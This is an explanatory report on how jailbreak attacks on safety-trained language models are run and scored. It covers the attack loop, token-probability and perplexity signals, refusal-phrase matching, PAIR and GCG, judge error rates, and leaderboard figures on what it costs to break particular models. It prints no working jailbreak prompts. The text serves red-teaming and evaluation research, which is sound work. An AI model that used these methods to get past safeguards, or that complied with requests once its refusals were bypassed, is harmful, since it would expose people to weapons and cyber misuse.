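# Refusals, self-assessment and perplexity as feedback in jailbreak attacks, and how well each measures success

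## Background: the attack loop, its three signals and the attack success rate

A jailbreak attack is an attempt to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it should refuse. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training data inevitably include harmful material, so it can often explain things its developer would rather it didn't. Developers therefore use safety training, a later stage in which the model learns to decline requests for things like weapon designs or malware. The text in which it declines is called a refusal. Companies that host their own models usually also add filters, which screen prompts and responses and can return a refusal when they catch something.

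A model can refuse too much as well as too little. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it complies with harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. Safety training therefore has to teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though the two can look much alike. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

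### The attack loop

People can write jailbreaks by hand, but it is slow work, and many attacks now run as programs. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, wrote out the structure that many of them share. In simplified form, for one harmful request, it goes like this:

1. Propose a prompt. Often a second language model, the attacker model, writes it.
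2. Send the prompt to the target model, the safety-trained model under attack, and read the response.
3. Score the response. The score may come from a list of refusal phrases, from a probability, or from a judge, meaning a model or classifier that decides whether the response fulfils the request.
4. If the score passes a threshold, keep the prompt as a candidate and perhaps stop. Otherwise revise the prompt in light of the score and try again.

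A feedback signal is anything the program computes from a prompt or response to choose its next prompt. The loop also ends when it uses up its query budget, the number of prompts it may send to the target.

The threshold can change during an attack. Early on, when there may be no prompt close to working, a low threshold keeps the most promising attempts available for revision. Soosahabi and Namsani also separate the judge inside the loop from a verifier that checks a limited number of candidates afterwards. Checking every response by hand would take far too long, so the faster automated signal guides nearly all of the search.

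### What the attacker can observe

An attacker with only text access sees the response and perhaps a notice that a filter intervened, which is roughly what any customer sees. If two prompts get the same one-line refusal, the attacker can't tell from it whether one came closer to working.

Token probabilities can show which of two refused prompts came closer to working. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a compliant opening token had a probability of 0.001 after one prompt and 0.2 after another. The target may have refused both times, but an attacker who can see these probabilities knows to build on the second prompt. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a random search that uses this signal, keeping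 a small change to the prompt if it raises the probability of a chosen opening token.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can also compute gradients, which estimate how changes to the prompt would shift those probabilities. This is always possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Providers of hosted models decide how much of this information to expose.

### Refusals, self-assessment and perplexity

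The simplest signal is whether the target refused. Refusals tend to be formulaic, so a program can search the response for phrases from a fixed list and count the attack as a success if it finds none. This method, called refusal matching, takes almost no compute, but it checks only wording and so can err in both directions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) told their human labellers to count a response as a jailbreak if it delivered usable harmful content, even if it opened with an apology. A response that opened with cheerful agreement but delivered nothing harmful did not count. Refusal matching would tend to get both cases wrong. An attacker model can also read the refusal itself, including any reason the target gives, which provides more information than a yes or no.

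Self-assessment is a model's own account or rating of its response or progress. The target might explain why it declined or rate how fully its answer met the request, and an attacker model might note whether its last revision helped. Ratings can rank failed attempts that refusal matching would treat alike, and because they are ordinary text, the attacker needs no special access. However, a model that mistook a vague answer for a useful one when writing it may well repeat the mistake when rating it. A separate judge avoids that particular problem but also makes errors, which researchers measure against human labels.

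Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, with lower values meaning more probable text. It is calculated from token probabilities rather than from anything the model writes about itself. It is convenient for guiding a search because it can change by small amounts, whereas a refusal is all or nothing. Perplexity alone does not show whether a text is harmful, since a recipe for soup and a recipe for poison can have the same perplexity.

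### How perplexity works

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where the term inside the sum is the log of the probability that the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. Equivalently, multiply the N probabilities together, take the Nth root, and invert the result.

If a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64. The fourth root of 1/64 is about 0.354, and one divided by that gives a perplexity of about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

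Because the formula averages over tokens, one improbable token raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. Changing one of the 0.5s to 0.001 raises the perplexity of the four-token text to about 13.4. In a hundred-token text whose perplexity is otherwise 2.83, the same improbable token raises it only to about 3.0.

Work on jailbreaks applies this formula to three different texts, and the results mean quite different things.

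The perplexity of the prompt measures how natural the attacker's text looks, which is no evidence that the attack worked. Any language model that exposes probabilities can compute it, so the attacker needs only text from the target. Some search methods produce near-gibberish, and Yi and colleagues describe defences that reject prompts whose perplexity is too high. An attacker can impose the same limit on the search to get past such a filter.

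The attacker computes the perplexity of a fixed wanted answer by writing that answer, or just its opening, and measuring the probability the target assigns to it after a given prompt. The average covers only the answer's tokens, conditioned on the prompt. The attacker needs the target's probabilities for text the target hasn't generated. A falling perplexity means the prompt is getting closer to drawing out that text, so it measures progress, but only towards one particular wording. The target could comply in other words while the perplexity stays high, or produce the wanted opening and then nothing useful.

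The perplexity of the actual response measures how predictable the response is to the model that scores it. High perplexity can flag garbled output, but low perplexity is very little evidence that an attack succeeded, because a fluent, standard refusal is also highly predictable.

### Attack success rate and its errors

Researchers usually sum up an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which they count the attack as successful. With n requests, a score s for each and a threshold τ,

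$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the score reaches the threshold and zero otherwise. If four requests end with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the ASR is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 50% at a threshold of 0.75. The denominator is the number of requests, not prompts, so a request counts as a success even if the loop fails nineteen times and passes on the twentieth. An ASR therefore means little without the query budget.

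The in-loop judge guides the attack while it runs, and the final evaluator, which can be a judge or a person, gives the verdicts that researchers report. Using one judge for both jobs saves resources, but it can cause failed attacks to be counted as successes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2.3% of failed attempts. On a request that the target never really answers, a loop with a budget of 20 prompts gives the judge 20 chances to make that mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. With 60 prompts, it is about 75%.

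Errors on similar prompts probably aren't independent, which would lower those figures. But the loop revises prompts towards whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. If the same judge then produces the reported ASR, every such mistake is counted as a success, and the result doesn't reveal it. A final evaluator not used in the search can catch some of these mistakes. Two judges with the same underlying model and similar instructions may still make the same ones, so it helps to have people check a sample.

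Timm and colleagues, a team at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, ran a check of this kind on their own evaluator. It combines three scores from the model GPT-5.4-mini: how far a response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. All three must pass. The team compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses to jailbreak attempts:

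| | Evaluator counted a success | Evaluator counted a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success (human label) | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| Real failure (human label) | 8 | 346 | 354 |
| Total | 196 | 404 | 600 |

A false positive is a failed attempt that the evaluator counts as a success. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that are false positives, here 8 of 354, or 2.3%. A false negative is a real success that the evaluator counts as a failure. The evaluator missed 58 of 246 real successes, or 23.6%. Precision is the share of counted successes that are real, here 188 of 196, or 96%.

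These figures slightly overstate the evaluator's accuracy. After a first comparison, the team blindly relabelled only the 84 responses on which people and the evaluator disagreed. They changed 18 labels, each of which then necessarily matched the evaluator's. Before the relabelling, the false positive rate was 2.9% and the false negative rate was 28.5%.

The same evaluator can have different precision on different targets. When a target is better defended, false positives make up a larger share of the reported ASR. The sample included 100 responses from GPT-5.5, none of which was a real success, and the evaluator flagged two as successes. Its false positive rate on that model was an ordinary 2%, but its precision was zero. If 100 of 10,000 attempts on a well-defended model truly succeeded, the evaluator, at its pooled error rates, would count about 76 of the real successes and about 224 of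 the failures, so only about a quarter of its reported successes would be real.

### Robustness in 2026

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of breaking their safeguards reliably rather than just once. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak technique universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

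| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |

The two lower prices are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first confirmed success. Depending on the domain, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks on either model. According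 to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but this must refer to a less demanding standard than universality.

False positives are very unlikely to have inflated these counts, because a universal jailbreak has to pass on 54 of 72 requests (75%), too many to reach through stray errors. False negatives are a bigger concern. In biology the evaluator missed a third of the real successes in the labelled sample, and at that rate a technique that worked every time would score about 67%, below the threshold. Strong jailbreaks may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and expert-guided attacks did reach the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the zeros in biology are still weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

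People have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Other models are much easier to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of May 2026, attacks on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor that still worked unchanged.

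The July edition covers no model released after the middle of that month. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. At 1.4% per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about a quarter of the time.

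FAR.AI also left out feedback loops and used only static attacks, whose prompts don't change in response to what the target writes. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target because of their cost, but noted that such attacks can be particularly effective where static ones stall. The model scores in *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety, security and privacy, suggest how large the difference can be. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Against a set of direct jailbreaks, GPT-5 scored 98.8, Gemini 3 scored 94.9 and Claude-4.5 scored 99.5. Against PAIR, a loop in which an attacker model revises its prompts using the target's responses and a judge's scores, GPT-5 fell to 75, Gemini 3 to 20 and Claude-4.5 to 96. A loop gets several tries at each request, so some of the drop may come from repetition rather than feedback.

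## Refusal phrase lists as a test of success

The best-known phrase list for refusal matching came out in 2023 with an attack called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It then swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the changes that make the target more likely to begin its response by agreeing.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured its attack's success in two ways. In one test, the target model had to produce a particular harmful string word for word, which a program can check without any judgement. In the other, it had to comply with a harmful request in any wording, which meant making "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior". Zou and colleagues noted that it might take a person to tell such an attempt from a refusal or an evasion,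 and the phrase list is a substitute for that person's judgement.

### How the rule reads a response

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR, reprinted the list. It has about 50 entries. Most are what one would expect, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot assist" and "against ethical guidelines". A match anywhere in the response counts as a refusal. (The caption above the reprinted list has this backwards, with a match meaning a jailbreak.)

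Some entries look odd, such as "creativity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee". "Awesome coffee" also appears in one of the nonsense suffixes that Zou and colleagues printed, so the entry probably catches responses that comment on the suffix instead of answering. "A bit unclear" may have a similar purpose, since Zou and colleagues found that a very long suffix made GPT-4 ask for clarification more often. Someone seems to have read failed responses and added words that would catch them. A list made that way fits the targets and prompts its makers used, but may fit others much less well.

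To see how the rule goes wrong, imagine a model whose developer has trained it to refuse requests for onion soup recipes.

| Kind of response | Invented example | Correct verdict | Phrase list's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in unlisted words | That recipe stays with the chef. | Failure | Success |
| Apology, then compliance | I'm sorry your last pot burned. Brown four onions in butter, then add stock. | Success | Failure |
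| Compliance that contains a listed word | Brown four onions in butter, then add stock. The toppings allow some creativity. | Success | Failure |
| Off-topic answer | Sailors once carried onions on long voyages. | Failure | Success |
| Agreement without content | Sure, here is a recipe for onion soup. | Failure | Success |
| Empty answer | (nothing) | Failure | Success |

Agreement without content is a particular risk with GCG, because the search rewards only the opening of the response. To guard against such answers, Chao and colleagues instructed one of their judges to rate an answer as safe if it agrees and repeats the request but adds nothing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their GPT-4 judge a similar instruction in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*. They also saw off-topic answers, so often from one small model, Guanaco, that they changed their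 prompts for it.

Long compliant answers are more likely to be mistaken for refusals than short ones, because they contain more words that could match a phrase on the list. If the program ignores capitalization, the entry "an AI" will also match "an airtight jar".

### Checking the list against experts

Chao and colleagues measured these errors while choosing a judge for PAIR. They collected 100 pairs of prompts and responses, had three experts label each pair, and used the majority vote as the correct label. The experts agreed 95% of the time. The team ran six judges on the same pairs. Two were versions of GPT-4, which rated each response from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. The others were the GCG phrase list, a fine-tuned version of the older language model BERT, a classifier from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, and the open safety classifier Llama Guard.

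The paper's percentages all fit a sample of 43 real jailbreaks and 57 failures, so readers can work out the counts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives (of 57) | False negatives (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 9 (16%) | 3 (7%) |
| Trojan Detection classifier | 81% | 6 (11%) | 13 (30%) |
| GCG phrase list | 80% | 13 (23%) | 7 (16%) |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 4 (7%) | 20 (47%) |
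| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 4 (7%) | 22 (51%) |
| BERT | 66% | 2 (4%) | 32 (74%) |

The phrase list did quite well on agreement, ahead of Llama Guard and GPT-4 Turbo, but it had the most false positives of the six. Chao and colleagues argued that false positives matter more than false negatives here, since it is better to understate an attack than to count harmless behaviour as a jailbreak. They chose Llama Guard on the grounds that it had the lowest false positive rate, although BERT's was lower and GPT-4 Turbo's was the same. The choice still makes sense, because BERT missed three quarters of the jailbreaks and had only two fewer false positives than Llama Guard.

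With so few examples, none of these rates is precise. The phrase list's 13 errors in 57 are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 14% to 35%. The range for GPT-4 is about 9% to 27%, so this sample can't firmly establish that GPT-4 produces fewer false positives than the list.

### What the errors do to a reported success rate

Real jailbreaks made up 43% of that sample, but they would be much rarer against a well-defended target. If an attack makes 1,000 attempts and 5% truly succeed, the list misses 16% of the 50 real successes, which leaves 42. It also wrongly counts 23% of the 950 failures, or about 218, as successes. A researcher would report about 260 successes, an apparent rate of 26%, but only 16% of those would be real.

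In general, if p is the true share of successful attempts, the list reports

$$0.84\,p+0.23\,(1-p)=0.23+0.61\,p$$

| True success rate | Rate the list reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0% |
| 5% | 26% | 16% |
| 20% | 35% | 48% |
| 59% | 59% | 84% |
| 90% | 78% | 97% |

The list overstates the success rate of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones, with the reported and true rates matching at about 59%. It also makes differences between success rates look smaller than they are. If better defences cut the true rate from 20% to 5%, the reported rate would only fall from 35% to 26%.

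Switching to a stricter judge helps less than expected. If 5% of attacks truly succeeded, Llama Guard's error rates would give a measured success rate of about 9%, and only 28% of the successes it counted would be real. All these figures assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every target, which is doubtful for any judge and especially for a fixed list of phrases.

### The list as a stopping rule

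When an attack uses a success test during its search, the test also affects what the search does next. One version of GCG looks for a single suffix that works on many requests. It starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones, so a false success can make it add the next request too soon.

Sun and colleagues relied on a phrase list even more heavily. They trained an attacker model over five rounds. In each round it proposed suffixes, and the system tried the most promising ones on the target. Any suffix whose response contained no listed phrase became training data for the next round. They also used the same list to calculate one of the paper's three success rates. They acknowledge that suffixes that don't work can get into the training data this way, and say they kept the simple check to save compute.

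A false positive in the loop can raise or lower the reported ASR, depending on the final evaluator. Suppose a loop has a budget of 20 prompts and stops at the third because the target refused in words that aren't on the phrase list. If the phrase list also determines the reported result, the failed attack counts as a success. If a stricter evaluator determines it, the request counts as a failure, though one of the 17 unused prompts might have worked. Adding the missed wording to the list prevents this early stop, but every addition makes the loop more likely to reject an answer that complied.

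A false positive rate of 23% could make early stops very common. If the target never answers a request, 20 independent prompts would produce at least one false positive 99.5% of the time, compared with 37% at the 2.3% rate of FAR.AI's evaluator. The real figure depends on how the target phrases its refusals, and ranges from 0% if it always opens with a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" to 100% if it never uses one.

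Stopping rules also complicate comparisons between attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks and let four of them keep their own stopping rules. An attack could therefore stop before using its whole compute budget, and a lenient rule could make it appear to need less compute than it did.

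### How later lists changed

Sun and colleagues adapted their 29-entry list from another attack, AutoDAN. They left out words such as "illegal" to reduce what they call false positives, meaning compliant answers that the list mistakes for refusals. When a positive means a successful attack, those are false negatives. The paper's limitations section uses "false positives" in that second sense, for failed attacks that the list counts as successes.

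Removing an entry can turn a refusal into a success but never the reverse, so a shortened list gives an ASR at least as high on the same responses. If "illegal" were removed, a soup recipe that mentions where it is illegal to sell soup from a cart would count as a success, and so would a refusal in which "illegal" was the only listed word. Sun and colleagues' list is stricter than GCG's in another respect, since it includes the bare word "cannot", which appears in many ordinary instructions. An ASR from refusal matching is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers publish their list.

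Their results show how much the list's verdicts can differ from those of other judges. The rows below cover 520 harmful requests, and all use attacker models that Sun and colleagues trained.

| Target | Attempts per request | Phrase list | Llama Guard | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 82% | 88% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 36% | 7% | 3% |
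| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 100% | 73% | 29% |

On Vicuna, a weak target, the choice of judge hardly matters. On GPT-4 Turbo with 50 attempts, the phrase list counted all 520 requests as successes, while the GPT-4 Turbo judge counted 149. The 50 attempts partly explain the perfect score, because a request counted as a success if even one of its 50 responses contained no listed phrase. In the Llama-2 row, Llama Guard flagged more responses as unsafe than the phrase list passed, so the list probably also rejected some responses that did comply.

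The list can also change which attack looks better. With the phrase list, AutoDAN scored 100% and GCG 98% on Guanaco. With the GPT-4 Turbo judge, AutoDAN scored 75% and GCG 91%.

A phrase list can occasionally classify a response correctly when people do not. Sun and colleagues present as a jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo's response to a request to train a model to make prejudiced decisions. The response cheerfully agrees at first, then explains why doing this would be harmful and ends with an appeal for fairness. Because it contains the word "unethical", their own list would have marked it as a refusal, which seems more accurate.

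### Thirty phrases on 215,000 responses

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used refusal matching on a much larger scale. They sent 2,622 prompts to each of 82 models and scored the roughly 215,000 responses with a list of 30 phrases. They ignored capitalization, counted error messages and blocks by the provider as refusals, and required a successful response to have at least ten characters.

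The minimum length rules out empty answers but little else. "I decline." has exactly ten characters, and most refusals are far longer. A set of 220 refusals that Helm and colleagues collected for another part of the study averaged 787 characters. IRIS, an attack in which a model explains its own refusals, also uses a length rule.

As a check, Helm and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether responses gave substantive help with the request. Because of the cost, they did this for only 493 of the prompts and 79 of the models, a total of 38,947 responses. The mean ASR on these responses was 51.3% using the phrase list and 22.6% using GPT-4o-mini.

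The two judges ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.87, but agreed much less about individual responses. The overall gap of 28.7 percentage points means their verdicts differed on at least 28.7% of responses. The average difference for a single model was 28.8 points, almost the same as the overall gap, so the phrase list must have given the higher figure for practically every model.

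If GPT-4o-mini was always right, the list's precision was at most 44% and its false positive rate was at least 37%, well above the 23% that Chao and colleagues measured for GCG's list. But there were no human labels, and GPT-4o-mini may have missed real successes, as GPT-4 Turbo did with half of those in the PAIR sample. Appropriate answers to harmless prompts, which made up about a tenth of the full set, probably explain little of the disagreement. On 100 harmless prompts, compliance was 73% by the phrase list and 68% by the language model judge, so the large disagreement must come from responses to harmful requests.

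*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that checking whether a response opens with a refusal substantially overestimates success compared with stronger evaluators that assess the response's meaning.

The choice of judge affected Helm and colleagues' findings about defences too. They tuned a defence on one model and applied it to others. The defence worked better when the source model behaved like the new one than when it came from the same provider, by 4.1 percentage points as measured by the phrase list but only 0.9 as measured by the language model judge. They translate the larger figure into about 8,800 more blocked attacks across all 82 models. By the same arithmetic, the smaller one would give about 1,900.

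### Where the list is still useful

Refusal matching takes so little compute that Helm and colleagues could use it on every response. The same text always gets the same result, and anyone can see which phrase caused it. A published list of phrases also stays available, whereas a provider can retire a hosted model that a researcher used as a judge.

The high correlation suggests that a list can roughly rank models by vulnerability if they are all given the same prompts. It is less reliable for comparing attacks, because attacks fail in different ways. One may mostly produce standard refusals, which the list catches, while another may produce off-topic answers that the list miscounts as successes.

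A list can also serve as a first filter. GCG's list missed 16% of the real jailbreaks in the expert-labelled sample, fewer than any other judge except GPT-4. In the example with a true success rate of 5%, a researcher who ran the list first would send only about 260 of the 1,000 responses to a more expensive judge, such as a model that scores answers against a rubric. The filter would lose 8 of the 50 real successes. Dropping entries that often appear in ordinary answers, such as "creativity", would reduce that loss, and the extra false positives would only give the second judge more responses to score.

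## PAIR: refusals and a judge's verdict returned to an attacker model

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues published in October 2023, gives an attacker model the full text of a refusal and asks it for a better prompt, whereas refusal matching only records whether the target refused. Later attacks have reused PAIR's loop and its instructions to the attacker model, and researchers still use PAIR as a baseline.

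### What the attacker model learns

For one harmful request, a single run of PAIR, called a stream, goes like this:

1. The attacker model reads its instructions, which include the harmful request, and writes a prompt.
2. The target model responds to the prompt.
3. A judge decides whether the response is a jailbreak. If so, the loop ends and returns the prompt.
4. If not, the program adds the prompt, the response and the judge's score to the attacker's conversation. The attacker comments on how the attempt went and writes a new prompt.

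The attacker has the full history of its stream, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so refusing one prompt can't make it more likely to refuse the next. The company that hosts the target could still notice a series of similar requests. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) argue for penalising attacks that need many queries, because each query is another chance to detect the attack.

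The target's response is the attacker's main source of information. It can show whether the target refused the request, misinterpreted it or answered a different question, although a stock one-line refusal shows much less.

The judge's verdict mainly determines when the loop stops, and it gives the attacker little new information. The attacker's instructions describe a score from 1 to 10, which could rank failed attempts, but Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge in their main experiments, and it only outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Since the loop ends at the first "unsafe", every verdict the attacker receives marks a failed attempt, which it could have inferred from being asked to try again.

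The attacker's comment on its own progress adds no new evidence, because the attacker writes it from material already in its conversation. Writing the comment may still help, since language models often do better when they write out their reasoning first. But it isn't a reliable record of progress. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the attacker, it tended to comment on its improvement before making a first attempt.

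### Results on early models

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They ran 30 parallel streams of at most three steps each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. The attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model.

| Target | Requests jailbroken (of 100) | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
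| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | none |

All these models are long out of date, so the figures say nothing about current safeguards. They are still useful for understanding the method.

Llama Guard judged responses both during the attack and in the final evaluation, so its false positives counted as successes. At the 7% false positive rate from the 100-pair comparison, 90 independent attempts would almost always produce at least one false positive. But Llama Guard flagged none of up to 9,000 responses from Claude 2.1, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 7%, probably because Claude 2.1 mostly refused plainly. The Vicuna result is less reliable, since a weaker target is likely to give more of the half-compliant answers that judges misclassify.

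The target could also write at most 150 tokens, or about 110 words, so a success means that the target began to comply, not necessarily that it gave a complete answer.

PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 88%, compared with 56% for jailbreak templates written by people. But PAIR needed only one of its 90 prompts to work, while the 56% is an average over ten templates scored separately. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to comparisons of this kind. The rate at which at least one of many attempts succeeds is different from the rate at which a single attempt succeeds, and it can be raised by making more attempts.

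### Feedback or repetition?

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt. Over 90 attempts, which is also PAIR's budget, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even without feedback.

PAIR varies the prompt. Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so resending the same prompt would have been mostly pointless. They set the attacker's temperature to one so that its 30 streams would open with different prompts. The attacker writes all 30 openings before it receives any response.

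Most successes came at the first or second step of a stream, even when Chao and colleagues allowed twelve. Beyond 50 steps, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop, so they chose many short streams over a few long ones.

The query counts also suggest that most successes came from openings rather than revised prompts. If the streams advance together, the first 30 queries are all openings, so no revised prompt can succeed before query 31. An average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna would then mean that at least 70% of the successes came from openings.

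That doesn't make feedback useless, because easy requests succeed early and drop out, leaving only the hard ones for the revised prompts. A fair test would compare 30 streams of three steps with 90 opening prompts, using the same attacker and requests, but Chao and colleagues didn't report one.

With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 93% of requests with the self-comment and 87% without it. But the same default setting, which includes the comment, scored 88% in the main experiment, so the 6-point gain is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same setting. The attacker could still read every refusal when the comment was removed, so this wasn't a test of feedback as a whole. Other changes had larger effects. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions cut the rate to 76%, and using GPT-3.5 instead of Mixtral as the attacker cut it from 88% to 69%.

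*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of misuse detectors, makes the missing comparison between using feedback and starting afresh, for a similar loop. Its attacker had up to ten turns and could see whether each earlier attempt had got past a monitor and jailbroken the target. The team ran the loop 20 times on each of 100 requests, then used the number of first turns that worked to calculate how well the attacker would have done by starting afresh every time. For example, if 4 of 20 first turns worked, the probability that at least one of three fresh starts would succeed is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

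Across the 100 requests, fresh starts beat feedback at every number of turns above one. This remained true after the team improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Feedback did better only when the attacker could also see successful and failed attempts from other runs, and the difference was negligible.

The calculation underestimates fresh starts. A prompt that works 2% of the time will fail in all 20 runs about two times in three, and the calculated chance for fresh starts is then zero. However, this attack wasn't PAIR, and it had to defeat a monitor as well as the target. One plausible explanation is that an attacker that has read its own failed prompts keeps writing similar ones, while a fresh start can try something different.

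Repeating a request can work even without an attacker model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B unchanged, 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software they used. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100, a strict language model judge found at least one success on half of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model with 50 responses per request, although they used a much higher temperature and noted that some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous. They argue that any attack scored on its best attempt should have to beat this baseline.

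Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied five attacks, including PAIR, in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They found that many common ways of optimising a prompt barely changed how harmful the responses were, but sampling more responses during the attack raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. These results are for the five attacks as a group and may not hold equally for PAIR.

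The quality of the verdicts may not matter much to the search either. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR and three other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. A separate judge scored every response afterwards, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. With that many attempts, the choice of judge used during the attack made no difference to the success rate, but more capable attacker models succeeded more often.

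Comparisons with one-shot attacks don't settle the question. Menon and Cheng ran PAIR with 20 steps against a single persuasive rewrite of each request, without feedback:

| Target | PAIR, 20 steps | One rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60% | 61% |

This result seems to count against feedback, though the two attacks also write different kinds of prompts. Menon and Cheng's cost-adjusted scores count all 20 steps for every PAIR success, so the runs apparently continued past the first success, where PAIR normally stops, and may have lost some successes as a result.

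*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the opposite result on two much stronger targets. PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 3.0% for a one-shot persuasive rewrite. Against Claude Fable 5, the rates were 4.7% and 0.4%. On both models, the PAIR runs covered only part of the request set. PAIR could also send up to 96 prompts per request, so repetition could explain the whole gap. Its successes against Opus 4.8 were again concentrated in the first two steps.

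Overall, repetition probably accounts for most of PAIR's success. Feedback may add something on hard requests, but none of these experiments measures how much.

### When a stricter judge checks the successes

Franco's PAIR results come from a panel of five judge models from different companies, and at least four of the judges had to agree. The panel was given only responses that the in-loop judge had already flagged, and it rejected most of them. The last column below is derived from the other two.

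| Target | Success rate, panel | In-loop successes the panel confirmed | Implied success rate, in-loop judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% | 29.6% | 16% |

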